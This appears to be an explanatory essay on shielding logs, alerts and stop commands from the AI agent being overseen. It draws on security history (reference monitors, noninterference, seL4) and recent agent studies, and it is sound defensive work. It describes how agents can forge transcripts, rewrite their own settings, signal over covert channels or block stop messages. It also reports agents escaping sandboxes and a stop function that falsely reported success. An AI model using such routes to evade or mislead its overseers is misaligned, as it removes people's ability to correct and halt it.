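# Protecting human oversight and correction channels from the AI system they monitor

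## What oversight channels carry and how an AI system could interfere with them

People who supervise an AI system monitor and control it through other software. They receive logs, measurements and alerts about it over a *monitoring channel*. They send instructions to pause, stop, restrict or correct it over a *command channel* to whichever component carries them out. Both channels usually run on some of the same computers as the AI system, so the system may be able to alter, delay or block what they carry, deliberately or by accident. Protecting the channels means arranging hardware and software to prevent this.

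Interference with oversight is a more serious problem with agents. The government guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes agentic AI as generative AI joined to other software so that it can reason, plan and act without human intervention. A program that runs commands on a server may be able to interfere with its own logs as a by-product of its ordinary work, while a chatbot that only returns text has little opportunity to do so.

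Suppose that a software company rents a server from a cloud provider and sets a coding agent to work on it. The agent consists of a language model and a program that passes the model's requests to tools, so that it can edit files, run tests, open network connections and start background jobs. A second program, the *supervisor*, checks each action against the company's rules, writes it to a log and raises an alert when something looks wrong. An engineer has a dashboard that shows the log and a button that stops the agent. One afternoon she asks the agent to free some disk space. It starts a script that deletes old database backups, and because of a mistake in the script it begins deleting recent ones too. The alert now has to reach the engineer, and her stop command has to reach the script, before the last good backup is gone. (The script counts: the *supervised system* is the agent together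 with every program it can control.)

### What each channel needs

*Authenticity* means a message comes from the sender it names. Without it, the agent could write log entries in the supervisor's name, or someone other than the engineer could send "resume". *Integrity* means the contents arrive unchanged, so "deleted 400 files" does not become "deleted 4", and "stop job 12" does not become "stop job 21". *Freshness* means the message is recent. Without it, a replay of yesterday's uneventful log could pass for today's, or last week's "resume" could cancel this afternoon's stop. *Completeness* means nothing is missing from the series of messages. *Delivery* means the message arrives in time to be useful.

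The same loss does different damage on the two channels. An altered or incomplete log misleads the engineer, perhaps for weeks, but she can still discover the problem and correct her understanding of events. A dropped stop command leaves the script running, and finding out later does not restore the backups. Alerts fall between the two, since a late alert may be little more useful than none. Digital signatures and sequence numbers let a receiver detect forged, altered or stale messages even after they have crossed a hostile machine, but cryptography cannot make that machine pass a message on.

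*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a log's integrity from its completeness. Signatures and hash chains, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, protect the entries that somebody wrote. Completeness is hard to check because no field in a log reveals an event that nobody recorded. Zhao proposes comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write and that every relevant action must reach, such as a mail gateway's delivery log. If the company's backups are in the cloud provider's storage service, the service's own list of deletions would serve as this record.

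After sending a stop command, an operator relies on the monitoring channel to confirm that it worked. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested this on three widely used coding agents. Claude Code's stop function reported success and removed the task from its list while the underlying process kept running. An engineer relying on that report would have wrongly believed the task had stopped, even though no attack was involved. Codex CLI stopped its task properly. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no tool to stop them. Each result held in all five runs, but the tests covered only one version of each product, so later releases may differ.

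The command channel has to carry more than the order to stop. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through mechanisms that the agent cannot tamper with. They also want developers to offer intermediate steps, such as throttling and isolation, short of full termination. Reversal is probably the most demanding order, because someone must have kept the means to undo the action.

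The European Union's AI Act will set requirements for both channels in high-risk systems. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt the system, for instance with a "stop" button. According to Zhao, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. Article 12 does not specify which records would prove a given claim about an agent, or who should write them.

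### The layers of a computer

Whether the agent can interfere depends on what lies between it and the supervisor. An *operating system* shares a computer's memory, processor time, files and network connections among programs. Its core, the *kernel*, needs powers that ordinary programs must not have. The processor enforces this difference with *privilege levels*, which prevent code at a lower level from accessing memory or settings reserved for a higher one. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) presents a protected supervisor designed for Arm processors, where applications run at level 0, kernels run at level 1, and there are two higher levels.

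Each program under an operating system also runs under a user account and can normally do whatever that account may do. Coding agents usually run under the account of the person who started them. Li and colleagues describe such an agent as running "at ring 0", the processor's most privileged level, but they mean this figuratively, since the operating system's kernel still has more privileges than the agent. Inside the agent, however, no boundary separates the user's instructions from text in a web page, and any action the model takes in response to either runs with the user's full authority.

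A *container* is a group of programs that the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with its own files, network and list of processes. All containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. A *virtual machine* imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The *hypervisor* is the software that creates virtual machines and allots memory and processor time to them. It runs at level 2 on those Arm chips. A rented server is often a virtual machine, one of several on the same physical computer. The *host* is that computer's own operating system and hypervisor, and the cloud provider runs it.

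In this arrangement each layer can read and change everything below it. A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is an exception because the hardware blocks all other software, including the host's, from accessing a region of memory and processor state. A *confidential virtual machine* is a whole virtual machine inside such an environment, and Arm, AMD and Intel have each designed a version. The host still decides when the enclave gets processor time, a limitation that matters a good deal for stop commands.

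*Attestation* lets someone remotely check what software was loaded. The hardware signs a statement containing a fingerprint of that software and its configuration, and a one-time value that shows the statement is new. The engineer's computer can compare the fingerprint with the expected one before trusting the supervisor's logs. But the fingerprint covers the software as it was when it started, and Abdollahi and colleagues caution that attestation does not prove the software remains uncompromised afterwards.

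The *trusted computing base* is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the protection. "Trusted" means that the protection depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. A smaller base has fewer places for mistakes, and people can examine it more thoroughly.

### Where the model runs and where its tools act

The rented server often holds only part of the agent. The model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produced, are usually in the model provider's data centre. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a design for containing dangerous models, describes how such a data centre runs a model. Ordinary processors queue incoming requests, distribute them among graphics processors (GPUs) and manage the model's access to outside services, while the GPUs do most of the calculation.

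The *harness* is a loop that connects the model to its tools. It sends text to the model, reads the reply and passes on any tool request. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that separates three components: the model with its harness, the *sandbox* where the tools act, and the session log. All three previously shared one container.

The monitoring channel therefore draws on both the model and its tools. On the model's side, it can record every request and reply, and in principle the intermediate calculations. On the tools' side, it records changes to files, running processes and network connections. For example, the model's reply shows that it asked for a clean-up script, but only the server's records show which backups the script deleted. The two records may not match, because an agent may claim to have run a command that it never ran, as Li and colleagues point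 out.

Commands also have to reach both places. If the engineer cuts off the model, it makes no new decisions, but the script on the server keeps deleting. If she kills the container running the script, the script stops but the loop continues. In Anthropic's design, the harness reports a dead container to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can ask for a new one. This is a sensible way to recover from crashes, but it also means that killing a container does not by itself end a session. The company also does not control the provider's data centre, so its only way to cut off the model may be to withdraw the access key the agent uses to call it.

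### Where the supervisor can sit

A *compromise domain* is the set of components that an attacker controls once it controls one of them. The supervisor should be outside the agent's compromise domain, and its placement determines what the agent would have to take over before oversight failed.

| Where the supervisor runs | What the agent must control to defeat it | What a hostile host could do |
|---|---|---|
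| In the agent's own process | That process, or the settings it reads | Anything |
| In a separate process under the same user account | The account, whose authority the agent already has | Anything |
| In another account or container on the same operating system | The kernel | Anything |
| Beside the agent in one confidential virtual machine | The kernel of that virtual machine | Delay or suspend both |
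| In the host's software, outside the agent's virtual machine | The hypervisor or the host's operating system | Anything |
| In its own confidential virtual machine | The supervisor's software, or the enclave's hardware and firmware | Delay or suspend it |
| On separate cores or a separate device in the same computer | The supervisor's software, or the hardware that divides the two | Interrupt any power or network that they share |
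| At a separate site | The site, its credentials, or the local parts that report to it and obey it | Drop messages in either direction |

Rules in the agent's prompt belong in the top row, but they are weaker than the row suggests because the model may fail to follow them even if the agent has not taken over anything. Security engineers would want a *reference monitor*, a checker that sees every access, resists alteration and is small enough to verify. Li and colleagues conclude that prompt rules meet none of these conditions.

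A confidential virtual machine protects its contents from the cloud provider that hosts it, but it doesn't protect a supervisor from an agent running in the same machine. Putting both in one machine is an easy mistake to make because the arrangement sounds secure. Abdollahi and colleagues use it as their contrast case and give each party its own confidential virtual machine.

Moving the supervisor out of the agent's virtual machine changes what the supervisor can observe. *Kairos* (2026) puts the agent's model, tools and processes inside one isolation boundary and a monitor outside it, so every effect on files, the network or control interfaces has to cross that boundary. The monitor does not have to identify whether a tool call or a script caused an effect, so starting the backup script in the background would not by itself hide its effects. However, this design adds both the host and the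 monitor to the trusted computing base. Mickens and colleagues go further and give the supervisor its own processor cores and memory, which the model's cores have no wiring to reach. They only partly trust the human administrators, who must vote on important decisions.

Distance protects the supervisor's judgement and its stored records better than it protects the channels. A supervisor in another city still depends on components near the agent to observe the deletions and to stop them. In the example, the best switch is probably the cloud provider's management console, which can power off the rented server from outside. Casper and colleagues report that Singapore's guidance for one popular agent likewise recommends putting kill switches on a control plane, a management layer separate from the agent and beyond its reach. The engineer would also need a *trusted path* to the console, a connection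 that assures each of them that it is dealing with the other.

An outside check also gives no protection on routes it does not cover. Li and colleagues found checks built into individual tools, so a refusal by one did not apply to the others. They add that a language model supervisor has to read text the agent wrote, wherever the supervisor runs.

### From accident to collusion

How much separation the company needs depends on what it expects to go wrong. Much of the interference engineers meet is likely to be accidental. When Anthropic ran everything in one container, its engineers could see only a single stream of events, in which a harness bug, a lost packet and an offline container all looked the same. To find the cause, they had to open a session inside the container, but it often held users' data, so in practice they could not debug it. Supervisors also fail. Li and colleagues simulated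 five kinds of failure in the model-based checkers of Claude Code and Codex CLI, from empty replies to no reply at all. In all ten combinations of checker and failure, the checker blocked the pending action after one to three minutes of retries. This is a *fail-safe default*, meaning that the system enters its safe state when it loses supervision. It covers only actions still waiting for approval, so it would not have stopped the backup script, which had already started.

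Oversight is also hard to protect when the agent has a legitimate right to change its own supervision. An engineer might ask it to reduce noisy alerts, or its account might own the log files. Operating systems can restrict a log so that programs may add entries but not rewrite them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) finds that most agents instead keep a plain log file, which a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. In their most permissive mode, all three agents that Li and colleagues tested could write to their own settings file, although the experiment did not establish that the new settings took effect. Two of the three could rewrite their own transcript. When a session resumed, all three accepted a forged transcript entry as a message from the user, in all eight runs for each agent. Tampering with the transcript can therefore affect the agent's instructions as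 well as the monitoring record, because the agent uses the same file to learn what people told it to do.

This matters even if the agent has no aims of its own. In an attack known as prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a web page or document and may be able to use the agent's permissions for their own ends. Isolation hardware does not help if the agent is permitted to edit the supervisor's settings, so someone has to remove that permission. Anthropic took this approach with access credentials, moving them to where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. It reasoned that narrowing the credentials' powers instead would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could do with the access that remained.

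Abdollahi and colleagues make a harsher assumption, that the agent controls its whole virtual machine, including the kernel. OpenAI has reported agents escaping their sandboxes during training, which makes this assumption hard to dismiss as theoretical. If it holds, everything in the first four rows of the table is lost, and so is any log that exists only on the rented server. Evidence survives only for things the agent had to request from outside, such as a network connection that another machine opened for it.

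The last possibility is that the agent colludes with the host. A dishonest employee at the cloud provider could arrange this, and an agent that had broken into the hypervisor would create the same problem for the engineer. *Kairos* allows for a fully adversarial agent but assumes an honest host. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the host may also be hostile, and rely on the enclave to stop it from reading or altering the supervisor's memory. They acknowledge that the agent and host could still pass information through *covert channels*, which are unintended paths such as the timing of operations. Their guarantees also exclude denial of service.

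That exclusion affects the command channel more than the log. A host that denied the *Airlock* supervisor processor time would also block the agent's access to files and the network, because both pass through the supervisor. Someone who controlled the network between the engineer and the server could do more harm by leaving the supervisor running and dropping only her packets. The agent would then keep working, within its rules and with every action logged, because the supervisor would never receive her order to stop it.

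## Formal arguments about mediation and separation

The US Air Force faced a version of this problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, but any of them might write a program that took over the operating system meant to restrain them. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a panel's conclusions about this "malicious user", who, much like a coding agent, is authorized to use the machine and is dangerous because of what he can program there.

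The panel did not think testing could settle whether a system was safe from such a user. Every known team that had tried to break into a system had succeeded, and Anderson adds that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. So the panel looked for a design simple enough to be proven secure.

### The reference monitor

The panel proposed the reference monitor, which checks each attempt to use data, a program or a device against a table of authorisations. The table has a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use, and each cell lists the permitted operations. The panel set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking.

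The checker must be *tamper-proof*, because its decisions can't be trusted if the agent can alter it. A supervisor that shares the engineer's account with the agent fails this requirement. If the supervisor has a separate account, the operating system's kernel keeps it apart from the agent, so the kernel becomes part of the mechanism and must be tamper-proof too.

*Always invoked.* In the backup example, the supervisor checks the agent's request to run the clean-up script but not the deletions, which the script makes by calling the operating system directly. Anderson allows a program to escape checking only if it counts as part of the security apparatus, so it must itself be tamper-proof and fully analysable. A script the agent has just written is neither, so the company has to put the check somewhere the script cannot avoid, such as the kernel's file operations or the storage service that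 holds the backups.

*Small enough to verify.* The panel applied this requirement to a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory but suspended that check while the operating system was doing work for the program, such as reading a disk. The operating system then had to do the checking itself, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify. The Linux kernel beneath a modern container has tens of millions of lines of source code, although any one machine uses only part of them. A supervisor that relies on a language model's verdict is even harder to verify, because nobody can analyse billions of weights and show that the verdict is right in every case.

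Anderson thought the machines of 1972 could support a system in which users could only submit queries and never write programs. The equivalent today would be an agent with a few fixed tools, say one that lists backups and another that deletes a backup more than thirty days old. A checker for those two tools might need a few hundred lines of code. Once the agent has a command line, it can write programs, and the checker has to cover everything the operating system offers.

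Even if the monitor checks every action against the table perfectly, someone must still decide what the table should allow. The engineer authorised the agent to delete backups. If the table restricts deletions only by folder, the monitor will allow both correct and mistaken deletions in the permitted folder.

### Trusted paths and the secure attention key

The reference monitor concept also depends on the system identifying its users correctly and on nobody interfering with their communication with it. Anderson leaves both requirements to other measures, but meeting them is a large part of protecting a stop command.

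In the 1980s, the US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually called the Orange Book, graded systems in classes from D, the lowest, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. B2 systems had to provide a trusted path between the user and the trusted computing base for login, and only the user could start it. B3 systems had to provide the path whenever a user needed to be certain of dealing with the trusted computing base, such as when changing a security level. The path also had to be isolated from all others and impossible to mistake for them. Class A1 required the same functions as B3, plus proof about the design.

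Two less well-known requirements in the same classes also bear on oversight. Testers of a B2 system had to establish that no unauthorised program could make the trusted computing base stop responding to other users. A B3 system had to monitor for a build-up of suspicious events, notify the security administrator immediately, and, if the events continued, take the least disruptive action that would end them. The engineer in the example wants nearly the same things: a stop button that the agent cannot disable, and an alert backed by automatic containment.

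A *secure attention key* is the usual way to open a trusted path on a computer with a keyboard. It works like this:

1. The person presses a reserved combination of keys, such as Ctrl+Alt+Delete on Windows NT.
2. The keyboard signals the processor, which runs the kernel's code before any ordinary program receives the keystroke.
3. The kernel recognises the combination and keeps it from other programs.
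4. The kernel suspends whatever was running on the screen, including any program that was imitating the login window.
5. The kernel starts the trusted program and gives it the screen and keyboard. The person then types a password or a command.

The user has to press the key first because a program can imitate a trusted window perfectly but cannot stop the keystroke from reaching the kernel. The key therefore does not protect users who forget to press it, a weakness that user experiments have examined. Products vary in how strictly they implement the idea. IBM's AIX lets administrators disable the key, and a key combination introduced in recent Linux systems may need help from the desktop software, which then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

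Pressing the key connects the engineer to her laptop's kernel but not to the cloud provider's console, so she and the console still have to prove their identities to each other. If she instead typed "stop" into a terminal window on the agent's server, software the agent can access would display the prompt and read her reply. The rule that only the user may open the path matters more when an agent can operate a screen and keyboard, because software that injects keystrokes could otherwise open the path and confirm a request in her name.

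### One machine that behaves like several

The security kernels of the 1970s combined the reference monitor with a single policy for the whole system. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, argued that a single policy forced designers to make exceptions. Under the usual military policy, information could flow only from lower to higher classifications. A printing program has to read everybody's files, so it must run at the highest level, but the policy then forbids it to delete low-level files after printing them. Designers gave such programs special privileges, but nobody had worked out what had to be true of those programs for the whole system to be secure.

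Rushby's worst case was the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages freely from a low-security system to a high-security one but required a human officer to approve each message going down. Its builders used a kernel that permitted only upward flow, so the downward path depended entirely on exceptions, and verifying those took far more resources than planned. Oversight of an agent poses the same difficulty, since records travel one way and commands the other, under different rules.

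The remedy was to design the system as if each component had its own computer, with wires only where the designer wanted them. If separate computers cost too much, the components can share one processor under a *separation kernel*, whose only task is to make the shared machine behave, for every component, exactly like a set of separate computers. The kernel contains no policy about who may read what. Components such as a file server or a supervisor enforce policy from inside their own compartments and need no special privileges.

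Rushby illustrated this with a device that encrypts network traffic. Its "red" side handles readable messages and its "black" side handles the network. Message bodies pass from red to black through the encryption unit. Packet headers must stay readable, so they take a bypass, where a small program called a censor checks that they look like headers and not smuggled text. The red software was too large to verify, so the design relied on the censor and on the absence of any other route from red to black. An agent resembles the red side, and a supervisor on its only route to the outside world resembles the censor. The censor reduced illicit traffic through the bypass to an acceptable rate but did not eliminate it.

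The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment in Britain had already built a kernel of this type, the Secure User Environment, which occupied about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34. Its designers kept it small partly by leaving out features. Each component had a fixed block of memory and its own devices. The designers banned *direct memory access*, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the processor, because it bypassed the memory protection on that machine. They also left out a scheduler, so each component ran until it gave up the processor.

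Relying on each program to give up the processor voluntarily was reasonable for an encryption device, which had one function, and Rushby treats denial of service there as a matter of reliability, not security. In an oversight system, an agent that never gave up the processor would stop the supervisor from running at all, even if their memories stayed perfectly separated. A kernel for oversight therefore needs a timer that takes the processor back. The ban on direct memory access would also be hard to keep, because graphics processors and fast network cards depend on such access. Modern machines place an extra unit between devices and memory to check the addresses, and that unit then becomes part of the trusted computing base.

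Rushby also proposed a method of proof. Suppose the machine performs an operation for the red component and moves from state *X* to state *Y*. Two equations must hold:

RedView(*Y*) = RedOperation(RedView(*X*))

BlackView(*Y*) = BlackView(*X*)

Red's view of the machine changes exactly as it would on a private computer, and black's view does not change at all. Four further conditions apply the same idea to input and output devices and to the choice of the next operation. Together they establish complete isolation. Rushby suggested dealing with permitted links by "cutting" each one, replacing the shared memory location with two unconnected ones, and then proving that nothing else joined the components. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) reports that the cutting argument was subtly flawed, but that the method for proving isolation had survived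 close scrutiny with minor changes. Complete isolation is of little use to an overseer, however, who needs links in both directions.

### Noninterference, and why only one channel can have it

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined what it means for one party to have no effect on another. Let *w* be any sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let out(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the machine has carried out *w* from its starting state. Let purge(*w*, *G*) be the same sequence after deleting every command given by a member of group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

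out(*w*, *u*) = out(purge(*w*, *G*), *u*).

A "user" here can also be a program or a component. If *u* sees the same thing whether or not *G* acts, then *G* can neither send *u* information nor disrupt what *u* receives.

Suppose the rented server has three components: the agent, a supervisor that keeps the log, and a switch that halts the agent. The agent deletes an old backup, then a recent one, and then sends the switch a thousand status requests. The engineer then presses stop. The test compares this sequence with one that contains only her stop command.

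| Sequence | What the log shows | State of the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that happened | Two deletions, a thousand requests, a stop | Halt |
| The same, without the agent's actions | A stop | Halt |

The switch satisfies the property on this sequence. If it kept incoming messages in a queue that the agent could fill, her command might be lost. The switch would then stay on "run" in the upper row, and the property would fail. Noninterference therefore rules out the agent blocking a command as well as forging one, provided the model includes the queue. A proof has to cover every sequence, which is easiest if the agent has no connection to the switch. In principle, then, a command channel can be free of interference from the agent up to the switch. Whether the agent stops depends on the link from the switch to the processors the agent runs on.

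The log necessarily fails the noninterference test, because passing would require it to look the same whether the agent had been busy or idle that afternoon. The company wants almost the opposite property, that each relevant action changes what the engineer sees. Noninterference cannot express that property, and a supervisor that recorded nothing would satisfy its definition.

A narrower version of noninterference is more useful for logs. Goguen and Meseguer also define the property for particular commands. In their example, commands to write, modify or delete a file have no effect on what a given user reads from it. The company could require the same of the agent's attempts to alter existing log entries. The requirement must cover only those entries, because the supervisor should record each refused attempt, and doing so changes the engineer's log.

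The command channel also becomes more complicated if the supervisor may throw the switch itself, say after fifty deletions in a minute. The agent can then affect the switch through the supervisor. The company still wants to forbid the agent from affecting the switch directly, but plain noninterference forbids indirect effects too. Rushby showed that the original definition makes sense in such a case only if the component in the middle consists of two unconnected halves. In the example, one half of the supervisor would keep the log and the other would work the switch, and only the engineer, outside the machine, could link them. Plain noninterference therefore permits only a manual stop button.

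Haigh and Young found a better definition in the 1980s, and Rushby adopts it. The test removes only the agent's actions that come after the supervisor's last action, rather than all of them, and the switch must behave the same with or without the removed actions. Under this rule the fifty deletions may lead to a halt because the supervisor acted after them, but the agent's own messages to the switch must have no effect unless the supervisor acts afterwards. The definition does not settle whether the supervisor judged the deletions correctly. As Rushby notes of the encryption device, specifying what the components in the middle must do is a separate problem.

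The number of sequences is unlimited, so nobody can check them one by one. An "unwinding theorem" reduces the plain version to three conditions on single steps. First, states that look alike to a component must give it the same outputs. Second, if two states look alike to the component, taking the same action in each must lead to states that still look alike to it. Third, an action by a party that must not interfere with the component must leave the component's view unchanged. If every operation of the machine meets these conditions, the result follows by induction for sequences of any length. Haigh and Young's version needs a different theorem, and its history shows the risk of relying on proofs that no computer has checked. Goguen and Meseguer's first treatment of indirect effects was incorrect, and Rushby, who had a computer check his own theorem, argues that Haigh and Young's was incorrect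 too.

What a proof of noninterference establishes depends on which version of the property it uses. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared the specifications used by a range of formally verified systems and found that they differed, often in small ways that complicated what each proof implied for security. Goguen and Meseguer exclude user authentication, fault tolerance and inferences people draw from information they are entitled to see. Their model also represents steps but not how long they take, so a switch that halts the agent an hour late can give the same output as one that halts it at once.

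### What the seL4 proofs established

For decades, proofs of this sort did not cover the program that ran. Even the Orange Book's class A1 required mathematical proof about the design but only an informal demonstration that the code matched it. Rushby observed that the verifiers of one leading kernel had supplied only illustrative proofs of its implementation.

A group in Sydney closed much of this gap with seL4. seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that provides little more than memory protection, scheduling and communication, and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. A program can use an object only if it holds a *capability*, an unforgeable token that names the object and the permitted operations. In *seL4* (2009), Klein and colleagues proved *functional correctness*, which means that the kernel's C code can do only what its specification allows. The proof implies that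 the code has no buffer overflows and that every call to the kernel finishes.

The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and took a little over two person-years to design and write. The computer-checked proof ran to some 200,000 lines and took about twenty person-years. Roughly eleven of those went on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable methods and tools. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct.

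A functionally correct kernel can still be insecure, because its specification may allow harmful behavior. In 2011 Sewell and colleagues proved that a program on seL4 can change only what its capabilities permit, which is the most important property for protecting a switch or a stored log. In *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013), Murray and colleagues proved an information-flow property, a variant of noninterference that allows for indirect effects, for all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel at the time. Their proof assumed that the hardware, assembly code, start-up code and compilation were correct. That same year, another team removed the need to trust the compiler for one version of the kernel by proving that the compiled program matched the C code.

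The information-flow proof holds only if the kernel is used under certain conditions. Each compartment must get the processor on a fixed timetable, whatever the others are doing. Devices may not interrupt, so programs have to poll for new data, and direct memory access must be off. The fixed timetable, which the Secure User Environment lacked, would prevent the coding agent from blocking the supervisor's turn. But a stop command that arrived just after that turn would have to wait for the next one, and an agent that needs fast storage and networking would run slowly.

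If the company accepted those terms, it could run the agent's whole Linux system in one compartment and the supervisor in another. An agent that exploited a flaw in Linux would then control only its own compartment. Mickens and colleagues also call for a formally verified hypervisor in *Guillotine*, a design that gives the supervisor separate processor cores. The supervisor's program and the rules it applies would remain unproved unless somebody formally verified them too.

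Later research examined how quickly a kernel responds and how information leaks through timing. In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), Blackham and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how long seL4 can take to respond to an interrupt. A command channel needs a guarantee like this, although the kernel's delay is only part of the time a command takes to arrive after the engineer presses the button. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge and colleagues addressed timing leaks by modifying seL4 to divide up shared caches, clear other hidden processor state at each switch between compartments and make every switch take the same time. They also found that the processors of the day gave an operating system no way to reset all of that state. In 2023, Sison and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that such measures can work, but for a general model of an operating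 system rather than seL4's code.

### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson described ways to leak data that such proofs tend to miss. A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it passes nothing to its owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program could encode the data in the amount of the bill it sends its owner. It could send one bit at a time by locking and unlocking a file that another program keeps trying to open. It could also alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use while a second program measures how much the computer slows down. Lampson called this last kind a covert channel.

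The supervisor's log, like the bill, is a legitimate output that the agent partly composes, so no separation kernel will block a misleading message in it. An agent that can slow shared hardware may use the slowdown to signal to another program without the supervisor's knowledge, or to delay the supervisor. From class B2 upwards, the Orange Book required developers to search for covert channels and estimate how much information each could carry, but not to eliminate them. A very low signalling rate may be tolerable, but delay should be judged by its longest instance, because the company can lose its last good backup if a single stop command arrives late.

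Timing channels leak information through shared hardware state, such as caches, that software normally cannot see. A proof can rule out only influence through things in its model, and the 2013 proof about seL4 did not cover timing channels, as Murray and colleagues stated. Researchers have since extracted secrets through such channels on commercial processors, including across boundaries that the processor was supposed to enforce.

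Faulty hardware leaves a separate gap. If a memory chip flips a bit in the kernel's tables, the machine can behave incorrectly even though the code is exactly as proved. Anderson also assumed working or fault-tolerant hardware, and noted that faults in large shared systems had shown little effect on security, apart from a few isolated incidents. That was a fair summary in 1972, when the worry was accidental failure, but it is much less reassuring now that attackers know how to cause faults deliberately.

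A configuration mistake can leave the supervisor unprotected even if the system has no other flaw. Someone has to decide which capabilities each compartment receives, and seL4 enforces that decision whether or not it is safe. If an administrator gives the agent's compartment write access to the supervisor's memory, perhaps to make debugging easier, the supervisor has no protection, even though every theorem about the kernel remains true.

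Defenders of formal verification reply that a proof confines doubt to a short list of assumptions. Instead of looking for a fatal mistake in several thousand lines of C, a reviewer can examine the start-up code, the processor and the configuration one at a time. Later work can remove assumptions from the list, as it did with the compiler. A failed break-in attempt doesn't narrow the doubt in this way. The reply seems right as far as it goes, and the proof is probably the best evidence anyone has offered for the kernel.

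But a short list of assumptions can include very large ones. "The hardware is correct" covers a processor with billions of transistors, whose detailed design its buyers cannot inspect. An intelligent adversary will concentrate on whatever the proof left out. Some assumptions also fail more easily than others. Exploiting a processor flaw usually takes expert research, while an administrator can break the configuration assumption with one careless change. Coding agents already run with write access to their own settings, so the configuration assumption is likely to fail first.

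## Calculations about getting a stop command through

Even a perfectly verified kernel cannot act on a stop command it never receives, and cryptography cannot make a hostile network deliver one. Protecting delivery requires a different default, and a few short calculations give a rough idea of its drawbacks.

### An authenticated stop message

*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on a stranger's orders. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command therefore needs proof of who sent it, just as a resume command does.

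Suppose that the switch that halts the agent is outside the agent's compromise domain and shares a secret key with the engineer's console. An exchange could then go like this:

1. The console writes "stop server 12, command 57". It uses the key to compute a *tag*, a short code that depends on every character of the message.
2. The switch computes the tag from its own copy of the key and discards the message if the two differ.
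3. The switch compares the command number with the last one it accepted and ignores any lower number.
4. The switch halts the agent and checks that its processes have ended.
5. The switch returns a receipt, "command 57, halted", with a tag of its own.

The key prevents forgery and alteration. Because the tag covers the server's name, nobody can redirect a valid command to server 21. The counter prevents replay, so resending last week's "resume, command 41" has no effect. The switch has to store the counter where it survives a restart, or an attacker could restart the switch and replay the old message. The receipt keeps the engineer from mistaking a lost command for a successful one. It should confirm that the processes have ended, not just that the command arrived.

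With a shared key, anyone who steals the switch's copy can issue commands. Digital signatures avoid this, because the switch then needs only a public key, which can check commands but not create them. The key that signs receipts must still stay secret from the agent.

If no receipt comes, the engineer cannot tell whether the network lost her command or the receipt. Her console can resend command 57, and a switch that has already obeyed it will only repeat the receipt. But without a receipt, the console can never safely stop resending. Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1997), in *Heartbeat*, proved that when links lose messages, machines crash and delays have no limit, no method can both communicate reliably and eventually stop sending unless it has a separate way to detect crashes.

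Resending a stop command works well against accidental message loss. If the network loses each message independently with probability 0.01, the chance that five attempts all fail is about one in ten billion. Resending doesn't help if an attacker discards every message.

### Why silence has to mean stop

If an engineer sends a stop command and somebody discards it, the switch receives nothing, just as it does when she is content and sends no command. The switch therefore has to do the same thing in both cases. If it lets the agent run when she sends nothing, it also lets the agent run when her command is discarded, whatever cipher she uses.

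The solution is to reverse the default, so that the agent runs only while it keeps receiving permission. Permission can be a *heartbeat*, an authenticated message sent every second or so, or a *permit* that expires, such as "server 12 may run until 14:05". If an attacker cuts the line, the agent stops. Mickens and colleagues include a heartbeat in *Guillotine*, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) applies the same reasoning to chips that regularly need new licences.

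Under the *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), agents send heartbeats to a server, which marks an agent unreachable after 2.5 intervals without one and notifies observers. Because these messages come from the agent, their absence alerts people that it has gone quiet but does not stop it.

Stopping a system when messages cease requires a timer. A *watchdog timer* is a counter that restarts the processor when it reaches zero, unless software keeps reloading it. Engineers devised it for crashes, but Stajano and Anderson (2000) pointed out in *The Grenade Timer* that it fails against malicious code, which can reload the counter as easily as the operating system can. They proposed a counter that not even the operating system can extend once it is running, although software can make it expire early. This suits a job of known length. If the backup clean-up should take ten minutes, the company could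 allow it fifteen, and the limit would hold even without a network connection.

Longer work needs a timer that only an authorised person can extend. Xu, Huber and colleagues, in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, built one for small connected devices. Extending it takes four steps:

1. The device's ordinary software asks the timer for a *nonce*, a random number that nobody has used before.
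2. The software sends the nonce to the administrator's server, together with an attestation of the device's software.
3. If the server approves, it signs a ticket containing the nonce and a number of extra seconds.
4. The software hands the ticket to the timer, which checks both the nonce and the signature before adding the time.

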